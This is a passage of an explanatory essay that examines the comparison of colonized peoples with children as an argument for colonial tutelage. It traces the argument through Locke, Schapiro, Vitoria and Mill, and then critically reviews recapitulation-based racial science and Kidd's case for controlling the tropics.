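# The comparison of colonized peoples with children as an argument for ruling them

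## Why children may be governed for their own good, and how the argument was extended to peoples

From the sixteenth century to the twentieth, European states, and later the United States, ruled other peoples across much of the world. Many writers who defended that rule compared these peoples with children. Adults run children's lives for the children's own benefit and hand over control when the children grow up, and these writers held that an advanced people could do the same for one that had not yet matured. Unlike a defence of empire based on the right of conquest or on profit to the ruling country, this childhood analogy implies that the ruler owes something to the ruled. Almost nobody objects to adults bringing up children, so a critic who rejects the conclusion has to explain how a people differs from a child.

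Colonies are much older than modern Europe, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* places the start of the modern European project in the sixteenth century, when fast sailing ships let states move settlers across oceans and keep sovereignty over them. Spain's conquest of the Americas, which followed Columbus's voyage of 1492, set off a long debate among theologians about whether Christians could justly take over other people's lands. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, the indigenous population fell from 250,000 to 15,000 in two decades of Spanish rule. European dominion reached its height in the nineteenth century. Britain governed India first through a trading corporation, the East India Company, and from 1858 through the Crown. European states divided up most of Africa in the century's last decades, and in 1898 the United States took the Philippines and Puerto Rico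 from Spain. The national liberation movements of the 1960s ended the colonial period. In its later phases, the usual defence of colonial rule was the "civilizing mission", the claim that "uncivilized" societies needed a temporary period of tutelage, meaning rule presented as guardianship that prepares a people to govern itself.

### Paternalism, competence, guardian and ward

Paternalism is interference with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. A government acts paternalistically when it bans a drug to protect the people who would take it, but not when it bans drunk driving to protect other road users.

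A person is competent if they can judge and manage their own affairs well enough to be entitled to do so, even if others could do it much better. A man who wastes his salary is still competent even if his accountant would spend it far more wisely, so the accountant may advise him but may not take control of his money.

In law, a guardian has authority over someone who cannot manage their own affairs, called a ward. Parents are usually their children's guardians. Courts appoint someone else when the parents are dead or unfit, and they also appoint guardians for some adults.

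### Locke on parental power

The classic liberal account of why adults may govern children comes from the English philosopher John Locke, in chapter 6 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that all men are by nature equal, by which he meant that nobody is naturally subject to another's will. He allowed that age, virtue or merit might earn a person deference, but not jurisdiction over others. Yet adults govern children from birth. Locke explained this by saying that children are not born in this state of equality, "though they are born to it".

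Locke derives parental authority from an idea about law. In his account, a free person acts as he pleases within the bounds of a law he can know, and only reason makes the law of nature known. An infant who cannot yet reason cannot know that law, so he is not yet under it and not yet free. Somebody else has to supply the understanding he lacks, and "he that understands for him, must will for him too". On this view, turning a small child loose would abandon him without making him free. When the son reaches the state of reason that made his father a free man, he becomes free on the same grounds.

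Locke spends most of the chapter limiting this power. It arises from a duty of care, so a father who stops caring for his children loses it, and a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child acquires it. It covers discipline and education, but not the child's life or any goods the child earns or is given. The power ends when the child has the necessary capacity, which English law presumed at twenty-one. After that, a father had no more say over his son's liberty than over any other man's. Grown children owe their parents honour for life, but Locke insisted that honour and obedience are different. He thought the power was better described as a privilege of children and a duty of parents than as a prerogative of fathers.

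Locke does, however, hold that people who never come to reason, whom he calls lunatics and idiots, remain under the government of others for as long as the incapacity lasts, which may be for life. This exception requires a defect in a particular person, outside the ordinary course of nature. The chapter never treats a whole people as such a case, and when Locke mentions parts of America where children stay with the mother after a separation, he cites those mothers as holding parental power like any others.

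### Schapiro on what a child lacks

To say that a child lacks reason can mean two different things, and the difference matters a good deal. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro has done the most to separate them. In *What is a child?*, Schapiro (1999) starts from the observation that treating someone like a child is wrong on its face unless the person is one. Such treatment means acting as if the person's life were not quite her own to lead, and Schapiro asks what about a child could make this appropriate.

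Schapiro's 1999 answer borrows from Immanuel Kant's political philosophy. PLATO's *What Is a Child?*, a commentary on her article from an organization that promotes philosophy in schools, explains the comparison. People in a state of nature, with no common political authority, need settled rules about property and justice but have nothing that could settle them, so they have to unite into a state. A child similarly needs principles for choosing among her desires but does not yet have a developed will on which to base them. An adult has what Schapiro calls character, a standpoint from which she accepts or rejects her own impulses and speaks in her own voice. Children work their way out of this predicament partly through play, by trying on different selves, and adults have a duty to help.

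Four years later, in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Schapiro distinguished two arguments that other writers had tended to treat as one. The proficiency argument is that children choose badly, so adults may choose for them. The attributability argument is that children cannot yet make choices that are fully their own, whether good or bad.

Schapiro thinks only the attributability argument works for anyone who also opposes paternalism toward adults. An injured adult may refuse life-saving treatment, and an illiterate adult may refuse literacy lessons, even if the choice is terrible. Howard Cohen, who argued for equal rights for children, concluded that if children lacked only good judgement, they should be given advisers whose help they could turn down, as adults can with lawyers. Schapiro replies that to justify imposing help, one has to show that the interference does not override the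 person's own authority, because that authority has not yet formed. She compares the child to a severely depressed friend who sets out to quit a job she normally enjoys. If it is permissible to stop the friend by a trick, the reason must be that the illness has taken over her deliberation, so that the decision is not really hers. It would not be enough that quitting is unwise.

Skill at choosing becomes relevant again at a later stage. When parents decide whether a teenager may drive, they ask whether he will crash, not whether the crash would truly be his own act. According to Schapiro, who has authority is already settled by then, and the parents only have to decide how to use it well.

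The PLATO commentary points out an obvious weakness in her account, which is that some people over twenty-one have no settled character and some under seventeen plainly do. Francis Schrag had raised a more general version of this objection in *The Child in the Moral Order* (1977). He looked for a trait that sharply separates older from younger human beings, bears on whether they need protection from their own choices, and appears near the usual age of majority. Language arrives too early, sexual maturity has no clear bearing on the need for protection, and good judgement grows too gradually to put the line at twenty-one instead of eleven or thirty-one. If competence is a matter of degree, he noted, then some adults may stand to others as a twenty-one-year-old stands to a twelve-year-old, which is very nearly the childhood analogy. Schrag kept the firm boundary anyway, because a society that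 gives it up loses a strong barrier against paternalism toward adults.

### The conditions on parental authority

Although the exact line is disputed, the reasons Locke and Schapiro give apply only under certain conditions, five of which matter for what follows.

Governing a child for its own good is justified only if that child lacks competence. An age limit is a crude measure of competence, and Locke noted that the law sometimes presumed capacity before twenty-one. But every adult was once under the limit, and ancestry does not determine who is under it.

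The child must also be developing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* describes a broadly Aristotelian picture in which a child is an immature specimen with a natural potential to become a mature one. The growth comes mostly from within, and parents assist it. Some philosophers reply that this picture misdescribes childhood. Schapiro argues that assisting the child's growth is part of what gives adults the right to rule. In her view, being ruled by adults is no better in itself than being ruled by instinct, so adults have to make it better by protecting the child's interests and building up her capacity to govern herself. A regime that is kind but keeps the child childish does not meet this requirement.

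The authority has to end at a known point that the guardian does not control. Locke imagined being asked when his son would be of age to be free, and answered, "just when his monarch is of age to govern". A father who thinks his son foolish at twenty-two cannot extend the term.

A guardian must be bound to act in the child's interest. Locke made this a duty and held that parents who neglected it lost their power, but he relied at least as much on affection. He thought parents were naturally so tender that they were unlikely to be too severe. Many parents have been harsher than he expected, but his general point holds for parents, though not for strangers. Schrag expected that if some adults took on the role of parent toward other adults, the vilest exploitation would follow, because they would lack the sympathy that usually restrains parents.

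Finally, outsiders must be able to check the guardian. In Locke's account, a father cannot make standing laws for his children or put them to death, since those powers belong to the magistrate, who has authority over parent and child alike. How early the state should step in is still disputed. *Why (and How) States Protect Children* argues against the view that the family is a "prepolitical" institution in which the state has only a minimal role. Even on that view, the state intervenes in extreme cases.

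### Why early liberals refused to treat subjects as children

Locke wrote about parents because a royalist, Sir Robert Filmer, had tried to extend a father's authority to a whole kingdom. In *Patriarcha, or the Natural Power of Kings*, published in London in 1680, twenty-seven years after his death, Filmer argued that the first kings were fathers of families and that the children of Adam, or of any man, could never have been free from subjection to their parents. He derived the duty to obey kings from the commandment to honour one's father. He also held that a king has the duties of a father on a larger scale and, "as father over many families", preserves, feeds, clothes and instructs them all.

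Locke replied that the commandment names the mother as well, so if parenthood made sovereigns, every country would need two. A father's power of command also ends when his children grow up, so it cannot justify ruling adults. And if political power were simply paternal power, and the prince held all of it, his subjects would have none over their own children, yet they have as much as the prince has over his. Locke granted that fathers probably did become the first kings in many places, but he argued that they ruled by consent, because their grown children trusted them and let them carry on. As proof, he argued that a father might put to death a stranger who had killed one of his children, and that he could not be doing so as a parent, because the stranger was not his child.

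Algernon Sidney, another English opponent of absolute monarchy, ridiculed the idea that a king is the father of his people. His *Discourses Concerning Government* (1698) points out that under hereditary succession the next heir becomes "father" of however many nations he inherits, even if he is an infant or stark mad.

A century later, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant attacked the benevolent version of the idea. He described a government founded on goodwill toward the people, like a father's toward his children. Its subjects must behave passively, relying on the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy and on his kindness for wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". He argued that law exists to make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's. People disagree about what happiness is, so no common law can rest on it, and each must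 be free to seek it in his own way. A state that decides how its subjects should be happy leaves them with no rights, even if its ruler is kind and judges correctly. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* lists this as one of several senses of the word in Kant, who elsewhere used it for a state where the same person makes the laws and carries them out.

Kant denied the vote to women, servants, shop assistants and day labourers because he held that a citizen must be a man who is his own master, though he admitted that this qualification was hard to define. He also wrote that a non-paternal government is the only conceivable one for people "who are capable of possessing rights". He meant the phrase to cover every human being in the commonwealth, but a reader who doubted that another people had developed that capacity could take it to permit paternal government over them.

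### The argument applied to peoples

Locke and Kant had ruled out fatherly government for adults who have the use of reason. Defenders of empire could accept this and still argue for ruling some adults, because a theory of history gave them grounds to think that those adults did not have the use of reason yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Scottish Enlightenment writers arranged societies in a sequence from hunting through herding and farming to commerce, and how liberals then combined this with their belief that everyone shares a capacity for self-government. On the combined view, that capacity emerged only at a certain stage of civilization. John Stuart Mill could therefore exclude both children and "backward" societies from his principle of liberty. The same entry, however, counts Kant among the thinkers who challenged the idea that Europeans had an obligation to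 civilize the rest of the world.

The result resembles Locke's account of the family much more than Filmer's. Filmer's subjects never come of age. The colonial ward is supposed to, and this made the argument attractive to people who believed in equality. Written out, it runs:

1. It is permissible to rule those who lack competence for their own good.
2. This people lacks competence.
3. We are fit guardians.
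4. Our rule will bring this people to maturity and then end.

Therefore, we may rule this people.

Four of the five conditions on parental authority have some counterpart among the premises, though premise (2) is about a people rather than an individual child, and premise (4) includes a promised end but no date. The remaining condition, that outsiders can check the guardian, has no counterpart, so a ruler could satisfy every premise while being the only judge of whether he did.

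Schapiro's distinction also raises a problem for the first two premises taken together. If lacking competence means choosing badly, premise (2) is fairly easy to assert of any people whose institutions one dislikes, but premise (1) would allow the prudent to rule the imprudent at home, which liberals did not accept. If it means being unable to make choices of one's own, premise (1) is much more plausible, but premise (2) becomes the claim that the adults of an entire people have no settled wills. Poor harvests or unfamiliar laws are no evidence for that. The argument looks strongest to someone who takes lacking competence to mean being unable to choose in premise (1) and choosing badly in premise (2).

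A defender might fall back on premise (4) and say that interference is acceptable when it aims to develop the other party's own power of choice. Schapiro considers a principle of this kind and rejects it because it would let some adults take charge of improving others while refusing to treat them as equals. Her objection assumes that the people being improved are adults in the relevant sense. A defender who holds premise (2) in its demanding form denies this, and so must still argue that a whole people can be immature.

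## The case for tutelage from Vitoria to John Stuart Mill

The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria examined the childhood analogy within fifty years of Columbus's first voyage but remained undecided about it. He wrote his lecture *On the American Indians*, usually known as *De Indis*, for the academic session of 1537–8 and gave it in January 1539. Reports of massacres and of native princes driven from their lands had given him reason to doubt that Spain was acting justly, so he examined the possible grounds for its rule, which he called titles, one at a time.

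Before examining the titles to Spanish rule, Vitoria asked whether the Indians had truly owned anything before the Spaniards arrived. The argument against them was that they were slaves by nature, Aristotle's term for people with too little reason to govern even themselves, and that slaves own nothing. Vitoria replied that a boy who cannot yet reason still owns his inheritance, because he can suffer a wrong, and that a guardian who looks after the property does not become its owner. He added that a boy, unlike an animal, exists for his own sake and not for someone else's. He then denied that the Indians lacked reason. They had orderly polities, marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops and a system of exchange, all of which require it. He attributed most of their apparent stupidity to a bad upbringing, and remarked that Spain had many peasants who differed little from brutes. He also did not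 think Aristotle meant that clever people could take power over others "in virtue of their superior wisdom".

Vitoria rejected several titles, including the claims that the Emperor or the Pope was lord of the whole world. He accepted others that gave Spain considerable freedom to act. For example, the Spaniards could fight if the Indians persistently attacked peaceful travellers and traders, or to rescue innocent people from human sacrifice. He discussed the title based on incapacity last, and wrote of it, "I dare not affirm it at all, nor do I entirely condemn it."

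Vitoria set out the case as its supporters might make it. They could argue that the Indians, though not wholly without intelligence, had too little to run a lawful state, and that they had no proper laws or magistrates, no literature, no careful farming and no artisans. If some accident killed all the Indian adults, the Spanish monarchs would certainly be justified in taking charge of the surviving children and youths until they matured. People who had lived among the Indians reported that the adults were duller than the children of other nations. If that was true, the argument went, the monarchs could govern the adults on the same basis, and could appoint governors and even new lords for them. If the Indians all lacked intelligence, governing them would be a duty of charity, "just as if the natives were infants", because they were neighbours whose welfare Christians had to look after.

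Vitoria required that any such rule serve the Indians' welfare "and not merely the profit of the Spaniards", and he thought that all the danger to the soul lay in this condition. The word "merely" allows for some profit. He also suggested that Aristotle's idea of natural slaves might lend the legal title some support, so that Spain could govern the Indians partly as slaves, which is hard to reconcile with charity.

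The example of the orphans supports caring for orphans, but it applies to Indian adults only if the reports of their dullness were true, and Vitoria had already given reasons to distrust those reports. Earlier in the same lecture he had cited the Indians' magistrates and laws as proof that they could reason, whereas here he repeated the claim that they had no proper ones. He probably accepted the principle that people who cannot govern themselves need guardians, and hesitated because he doubted the reports.

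### Mill's two conditions

Vitoria blamed upbringing for the Indians' apparent dullness, but he did not explain how a ruler might correct it. Three centuries later the English philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to. Mill worked for the East India Company for about half his life, and he is the best-known liberal opponent of paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may coerce a member of a civilized community only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason.

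Along with children, Mill excepted societies he called backward, in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", meaning legally under age. He wrote that despotism is a legitimate way to govern such people, provided that the ruler aims at their improvement and his means are justified by "actually effecting that end".

The second condition requires more than Vitoria did, because a ruler who means well and fails does not meet it. The political scientists Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), retell Mill's account of such a failure in Bengal. British administrators wanted to put a fixed limit on what the government took from the land. They mistook the zemindars, a hereditary class of rent collectors, for a landed gentry, and made them landlords. They had hoped for landlords on the English model, who would improve their estates, but Mill wrote that they got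 Irish ones, who did nothing for the land. He blamed the mistake on the inability of ordinary minds to imagine a society fundamentally different from their own. His explanation makes the second condition hard to rely on, because ordinary minds would do most of the governing, and nobody can tell whether their means will work until they have used them on the people concerned.

Mill allowed despotism only until people could be improved by conviction or persuasion. After that, the principle of liberty applied to them in full. His treatment of the Mormons shows how he used this test. He thought their polygamy directly infringed the principle of liberty, yet he opposed any crusade against it and told its critics to send missionaries instead. He thought the Mormons were badly wrong but could be reasoned with. Nonage in Mill's sense therefore differs from both incapacities that Schapiro separated.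 A people is in its nonage when discussion cannot improve it, whether or not it chooses badly and whether or not its members have wills of their own.

In an essay on non-intervention from the same year, excerpted as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, Mill argued that barbarians have no rights as a nation, except a right to treatment that will fit them to become one as early as possible. He reasoned that the ordinary rules between states depend on both sides keeping them, and he thought barbarians could not be relied on to do so. In his view, the universal rules of morality between individuals still applied to them.

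### From obedience to self-government

In the passage in *On Liberty*, which is less than a paragraph long, Mill does not explain how a despot could make people capable of free discussion. He does so in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he describes a series of lessons that a people has to learn in sequence. Chiu and Taylor have reconstructed the series in the most detail.

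Mill's account begins with people living in what he called "savage independence", fighting and plundering one another. He thought they needed an absolute ruler to teach them to obey. Obedience comes first because it brings peace, and people do not learn to work patiently while their neighbours may attack at any moment. Patient work comes second, because it disciplines the mind and produces the material goods that civilized society requires. Mill valued these two habits so highly that he thought they might justify even slavery at this very early stage. But as the political theorist Tunick (2006) points out in *Tolerant Imperialism*, Mill held that no modern civilized people should use slavery to civilize anyone.

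In Mill's account, people who have learned only to obey are not much closer to governing themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view that savages cannot govern themselves because they love freedom too much, and slaves cannot because training in obedience has stifled their reason. The ruler therefore has to move from "a government of will to one of law". He lays down general rules instead of giving orders for each task, and keeps enough force in reserve to make people follow them. He cannot regulate every detail of work and life, so people have to decide a great deal for themselves. They must learn obedience before this stage, since general rules are useless among people who will not obey anybody.

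Mill's example of this kind of government was the Jesuit settlements in Paraguay. Chiu and Taylor find the example unpromising, because Mill was sceptical of that form of socialism elsewhere. They suggest peasant ownership, from his *Principles of Political Economy*, as a better one. A peasant who owns his land, or pays a rent that cannot rise, has good reason to plan and save because he keeps whatever he produces beyond any rent he owes. Solving the many small problems of running a farm also exercises his mind. Chiu and Taylor add that a demagogue would find it hard to stir up citizens with these habits. This is a plausible extension of Mill, but he did not make peasant ownership a stage in *Considerations*.

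Prudent, law-abiding people may still give in to a local bully and care about nothing beyond the nearest market town. The ruler must now encourage a willingness to resist tyranny and a sense of belonging to a nation. Resistance could threaten the ruler himself, but he can direct it at local lords by siding with his subjects against them. Mill remarked that obedience to a distant monarch is "liberty itself" compared with rule by the lord of the neighbouring castle. People who join this struggle also discover that they share interests with others across a wide territory.

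The last step before self-government is to call representatives of the people into council. They can only advise, an arrangement Mill described as "representative institutions without representative government". The representatives learn about public business and share that knowledge at home. Their constituents get used to discussing public business when they choose or petition representatives, and a tradition develops that government rests on general consent. A constitution may later give that tradition legal force.

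One merit of this scheme is that it recognizes that a guardian can hold people back by continuing to teach obedience after they have learned it. Mill thought that the priestly hierarchy of Egypt and the paternal despots of China had been fit instruments for bringing their peoples part of the way, but that both countries then came to a permanent halt because they lacked mental liberty and individuality.

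Mill also wrote, in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Mill's Considerations on Representative Government* (2023), that a people may be unprepared for good institutions, but that kindling a desire for them is a necessary part of the preparation. He thought that advocating a form of government was often the only available way to educate a nation to claim it and make it work. This is in tension with *On Liberty*, which permits despotism only over people whom discussion cannot improve. If advocacy can educate a people, then discussion can improve them, at least to some extent.

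### Why a despot would work toward his own removal

Chiu and Taylor call Mill's legitimate ruler a self-extinguishing despot. As he leads his subjects through the later stages, they become better able to do without him, and he is entitled to rule only as long as he continues to prepare them in this way. Chiu and Taylor ask why anyone with absolute power would do so.

Chiu and Taylor find part of an answer in Mill's remarks on ancient Israel, where the prophets challenged the authority of kings and priests. Mill called such "antagonism of influences" the only real security for continued progress. They apply the idea to the monarch who supports his subjects against the local lords. Even if he does so only to win, he leaves his heirs with subjects who know how to resist, so on this account progress does not depend on the ruler being good. They compare this with Kant, who expected that kings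 would have to grant freedoms and share power to pay for their wars.

This depends on a ruler needing his subjects' help against a rival, and a foreign power with its own army and treasury may not need it. Mill described the effect of removing such pressures on the Indian princes under British protection. They no longer had to fear rebellion or conquest, which he called the only checks on them, and he thought many became so oppressive or so feeble that they ruined their countries. The same reasoning seems to apply to the British government that protected them.

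Mill nevertheless turned to foreign rulers. He thought a native monarch with enough ability would be a "rare accident", since native rulers usually share the general weaknesses of their people. Rulers from a more advanced society, he argued, could carry a people "rapidly through several stages of progress" and would hold power securely enough to finish the work. Chiu and Taylor reply that this deals with ability and time but leaves the problem of the rulers' motive unsolved, or makes it worse. A native despot may at least share a language and a religion with his subjects. Trade and prestige might lead Britain to provide courts and infrastructure in a dependency, but these are only the first of many steps toward self-government.

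Mill otherwise relied on the rulers' conscience. He called rulers who do not even aim at improving a dependency "selfish usurpers", and despite serious doubts about foreign rulers he trusted the professional administrators of the East India Company. Chiu and Taylor find this trust surprising, because in *The Subjection of Women* Mill called it a commonplace that men in general are unfit for power. He opposed giving husbands arbitrary power over their wives, even though husbands and wives often have affection and common interests, while colonial officials and their subjects might have neither. Locke had relied on parents' affection to restrain their power, and Mill had no comparable restraint. The weak point of his version of the childhood analogy is therefore its third premise, that the rulers are fit guardians. Chiu and Taylor take Mill's theory more seriously than most, but they do not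 think he solved this problem.

### Mehta, Pitts and Tunick on Mill

Chiu and Taylor were responding to scholars who regarded Mill as an uncritical apologist for empire, particularly Uday Singh Mehta in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999) and Jennifer Pitts in *A Turn to Empire* (2005). According to them, Pitts argues that Mill offered little more than a rough contrast between barbarians and the civilized, and did not analyze how development happens within a society. They report that she also says he avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse.

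The stages in *Considerations* make the first charge hard to maintain. On the second, Chiu and Taylor point to Mill's part in the case of Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, who answered an uprising in 1865 with martial law, floggings and executions. Mill led the members of Parliament who wanted Eyre put on trial. His campaign to prosecute one governor shows that he took abuses seriously, but it does not answer Pitts's question of whether colonial rule tends to produce them.

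Mehta objects instead that Mill puts progress above consent and loses sight of individuals by letting their society's collective history settle their rights. According to Tunick, Mehta also accuses Mill of infantilizing Indians by treating their experience as provisional, something for enlightened guides to correct and complete, when Indians already had a way of life that made sense to them. The detail in Mill's stages of development does not answer this objection. Mehta agrees that Mill had a precise path in mind, and a more precise path only specifies more exactly what Mill thought Indians had yet to learn.

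Tunick defends Mill by looking at what he wanted the British to do in India. On Tunick's reading, civilizing a people meant establishing the rule of law and the habits of cooperation that help a society cope with famine and disease, not turning Indians into Englishmen. Mill opposed teaching the Bible in government schools, and asked how English Protestants would feel about placing their children in a Catholic seminary. In 1836 he drafted a despatch in favour of government support for Oriental learning, after Thomas Macaulay, a member of the governing council in India, had persuaded the administration to spend its education funds on English instruction alone. The minister responsible for the East India Company overruled Mill. Tunick concludes that the despotism Mill defended was government without consent, but that it was not arbitrary and left Indians with legal rights.

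Much of the disagreement concerns one sentence of *On Liberty*, where Mill writes that he is not aware that "any community has a right to force another to be civilized". Tunick reads "any community" literally and concludes that the sentence protects India too, at least against violent or arbitrary force. Chiu and Taylor note that Mill was writing about the Mormons, who were open to persuasion, and they apply the sentence only to peoples of that sort. Their reading seems better, because in the essay on non-intervention Mill said it was likely to be for the benefit of barbarians "that they should be conquered and held in subjection by foreigners". Tunick suggests that Mill was using such words loosely, but that seems unlikely for so careful a writer.

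If Tunick is right, Mill was a much gentler guardian than his critics allow, but still a guardian. Tunick grants that Mill's policy denied Indians the chance to govern themselves, at least for a time, and that even a compulsory vaccination campaign ultimately rests on the threat of force. He also suggests Mill would have replied that Britain was not taking self-government away from Indians, since Mill thought they had lived under despots before the British came. This is a serious point, and it may justify removing a despot. But the despot's former subjects would then be free to choose their own government, unless they are incapable of it, so the reply still depends on the claim that they are in their nonage.

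### A condition of society, not of birth

Many defenders of empire argued instead that some races are inferior by birth. Mill repeatedly rejected this idea, though the word "race" in the nonage passage can make him sound like one of them. Tunick quotes him calling it "vulgar" to trace differences of conduct and character to inherent natural differences. When others said that the Irish were lazy by nature, Mill blamed the land tenure system, in which tenants competing for land drove rents so high that nobody gained anything by working harder. He observed that no labourers worked harder than the Irish in England or America. He told the essayist Thomas Carlyle that even if there were original differences between races, they would give nobody a right to subdue a people. James Hunt, founder of the Anthropological Society of London, attacked Mill in 1866 for failing to see that some races were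 innately unfit.

Mill also thought that Europeans had once needed the same kind of schooling. He credited the medieval Church with curbing their unruly passions, and mentioned the Truce of God, its attempt to suspend private warfare for four days and five nights of every week. Still, he made some ugly remarks, writing that savages are always liars, describing Native Americans as indolent, and implying that only communities of European race had any claim to be important. Tunick answers that Mill, in his *Principles*, traced traits such as indolence to insecure property and bad government, which people can change. That explains only some of these remarks, but none of them implies a theory of heredity.

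Mill needed this position because, if incapacity were inborn, no ruler could educate a people out of it and tutelage could not lead to maturity. But the position also creates a problem for the comparison with children. An Irishman who looked idle in Cork and worked hard in Boston was a competent adult in both places, but he had a reason to work only in Boston. If bad institutions explain why a people seems incapable, the natural remedy is to change the institutions, whereas a small child would remain incapable under any institutions. Mill could reply that habits of political cooperation form much more slowly than habits of work, and he may well be right. That would be a reason to expect reform to take a long time, but it would not by itself make the people like children.

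India may also not have fitted Mill's idea of an uncivilized society. Tunick reports that Mill described such societies as thinly scattered, with no commerce, manufacturing, agriculture or administration of justice. India had dense populations, farmers, artisans and courts. Mill called its people barbarous in one work and semibarbarous in another, and never made clear whether rulers should treat the two conditions differently.

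Mill had a low opinion of the English working class's character, Tunick notes, but he held that nobody should treat workers like children, and he came to argue that they should have their own representatives, from whom the rest of Parliament could learn. He was not yet willing to say this about Indians. Tunick attributes the difference to Mill's belief that progress required a clash of rival powers and opinions, which Europe had and which despotism and some of the prevailing religions had prevented in India. Mill therefore applied his test for liberty to Indian society as a whole. An educated man in Calcutta who could argue as well as any Company official would pass that test as an individual, but would still have no vote on how Britain governed him. Locke, by contrast, asked whether the particular son had come to the use of reason. Mill did expect Indians to hold the higher offices one day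 and to run their country without British help, though not soon.

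## The scientific claim that colonized adults resembled European children

Mill blamed institutions when a people seemed incapable, so he thought their nonage could end once the institutions improved. Many of his contemporaries thought the cause was biological. They claimed that adults in much of Africa, Asia and the Americas had stopped developing at a stage that European children pass through, and they drew their main argument from the study of embryos. If they were right, a defender of empire could cite science for the second premise of the childhood analogy, that the people to be ruled lacks competence, and no longer needed travellers' reports of the kind Vitoria had distrusted.

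### From embryos to peoples

The argument relied on recapitulation theory, which holds that a growing individual repeats the adult stages of its ancestors in the order in which they evolved. Early versions of the idea predate Darwin. Davidson's *The Recapitulation Theory and Human Infancy* (1914) traces them to a time when naturalists ranked all animals on a single scale, with worms at the bottom and mammals at the top. In 1805 the German naturalist Lorenz Oken wrote that a tadpole is a true snail and that its tail is the snail's foot.

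The zoologist Ernst Haeckel gave the idea an evolutionary form in 1866, which he called the biogenetic law. He summed it up as "ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny", meaning that the growth of an individual repeats the evolutionary history of its line. Oxford University Press' *Ernst Haeckel and the Biogenetic Law* breaks his theory into three rules. According to the rule of correspondence, each stage of an embryo matches the adult form of some ancestor, so a fertilized human egg corresponds to a single-celled organism and a human embryo with gill slits to an adult fish. According to the rule of terminal addition, evolution adds each new stage at the end, so humans appeared when the embryo of an ape went one step further. This would make gestation longer with every new species, so the rule of truncation allows the earlier stages to shorten.

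Haeckel's rules put living things in a single line with human beings at the top. Darwin's theory describes a branching bush, on which chimpanzees and humans both descend from an ancestor that was neither. The racial argument needed the line. Written out, it runs:

1. An individual's growth repeats the adult stages of its ancestors.
2. The adults of "lower" races living today are at a stage that the ancestors of Europeans once reached as adults.
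3. Therefore, European children pass through the adult stage of those races and go beyond it.
4. Therefore, the adults of those races have the minds of European children.

Anyone who accepted (4) could add that children cannot govern themselves and conclude that these adults could not either. But embryology bears only on (1). Premise (2) treats some living peoples as if they were the ancestors of others, although any two living peoples have had the same length of time to evolve since their last common ancestors. Premise (4) is about minds, while most of the evidence for (1) concerned gill slits, tails and other parts of the body.

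### Vogt, Spencer and Hall

In lectures published in English in 1864 and quoted by Oxford University Press, Carl Vogt, a professor of natural history in Geneva, wrote that the brains of black people resembled those of white children in their rounded top and less developed rear lobe. He thought the bulge of the parietal lobe made black people's brains resemble those of white women. He concluded that such a brain belonged "by the side of that of a white child". Vogt accepted that the same measurements placed European women at that level too.

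Vogt extended the comparison to the intellectual faculties, in which he claimed that a grown black man has "the nature of the child" (quoted in Gould, *Ever Since Darwin*, 1977). He admitted that some African peoples had founded states, but dismissed this because he thought the race as a whole had done nothing for human progress. Founding a state is surely strong evidence against having a child's mind, and Vitoria had already made much the same point about the Indians.

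Vogt published these comparisons before Haeckel named his law, though older versions of recapitulation were well known. The law therefore gave Europeans a mechanism that seemed to explain an idea they already had, that other peoples were childlike.

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer wrote, without appealing to anatomy, that the intellectual traits of uncivilized people are "traits recurring in the children of the civilized". Others looked for evidence in anatomy, art and behaviour. According to Gould, the French anatomist Etienne Serres argued that black men were primitive because the navel stays close to the penis throughout their lives, while in white children the distance grows. The American palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope compared Stone Age cave art with the drawings of white children and of living "primitive" adults. The English writer Havelock Ellis claimed that white children,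 white criminals and South American Indians generally do not blush. Someone who began with a ranking of races could always find a few traits that agreed with it, because there were so many to choose from.

The American psychologist G. Stanley Hall, president of Clark University, applied the theory to the mind most systematically. Following Haeckel and Spencer, he held that each child relives the mental history of the species, from before savagery to civilization. He added that each stage stimulates the next, so a child must live through them all to develop normally. This implied that teachers should adapt lessons to the child's stage instead of hurrying toward adult studies, and it made Hall an influential school reformer.

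The chapter on "adolescent races" in Hall's *Adolescence* (1904) applies the same scheme to colonized peoples. Hall thought that most "savages" were in most respects children, or rather adolescents, since they were sexually mature. But he severely criticized the colonial powers, which he thought were destroying these peoples by exploiting them and forcing civilization on them too fast. He wanted rulers to study and protect them and let them develop at their own pace, much as he wanted teachers to treat the young. He also believed that people can pass on acquired traits to their children, and that adolescence is when the environment most affects what they pass on. Calling a race adolescent was therefore partly a compliment to its prospects, though it still left Europeans to decide what stage other adults had reached.

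### Kidd on the control of the tropics

In 1898, when the United States was deciding whether to annex the Philippines, opponents cited the statesman Henry Clay, who had said that God would not create a race incapable of self-government. The Reverend Josiah Strong, whom Gould quotes, replied that Clay had spoken before science showed that "races develop in the course of centuries as individuals do in years". Strong argued that an undeveloped race reflected no worse on God than an undeveloped child did.

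The English social theorist Benjamin Kidd made the fullest political case that year, first in three articles in the *Times* and then in a short book, *The Control of the Tropics*. The Spectator's *Mr. Kidd on the Control of the Tropics* welcomed the articles as an exhaustive analysis of a vital question. Kidd started from trade. Britain and the United States bought rubber, coffee, sugar, tea and tobacco from the tropics, and he calculated that their combined trade with the region was worth about 44 percent as much as their trade with all other countries outside the English-speaking world. He expected the industrial nations to compete harder for this trade as the temperate regions filled up. He concluded that they could not leave the tropics alone and that the only question was how to control them.

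Kidd rejected the existing ways of ruling the tropics. He condemned the Dutch system in Java, where the government had used forced labour to grow crops for sale in Europe, as a relic of the plantation. He thought France and Germany were deluded in hoping to settle Africa, because white people could never acclimatize there. In the tropics, he wrote, the white man lives "only as a diver lives and works under water". He also rejected the liberal British hope that tropical possessions would become modern states governed by their own people.

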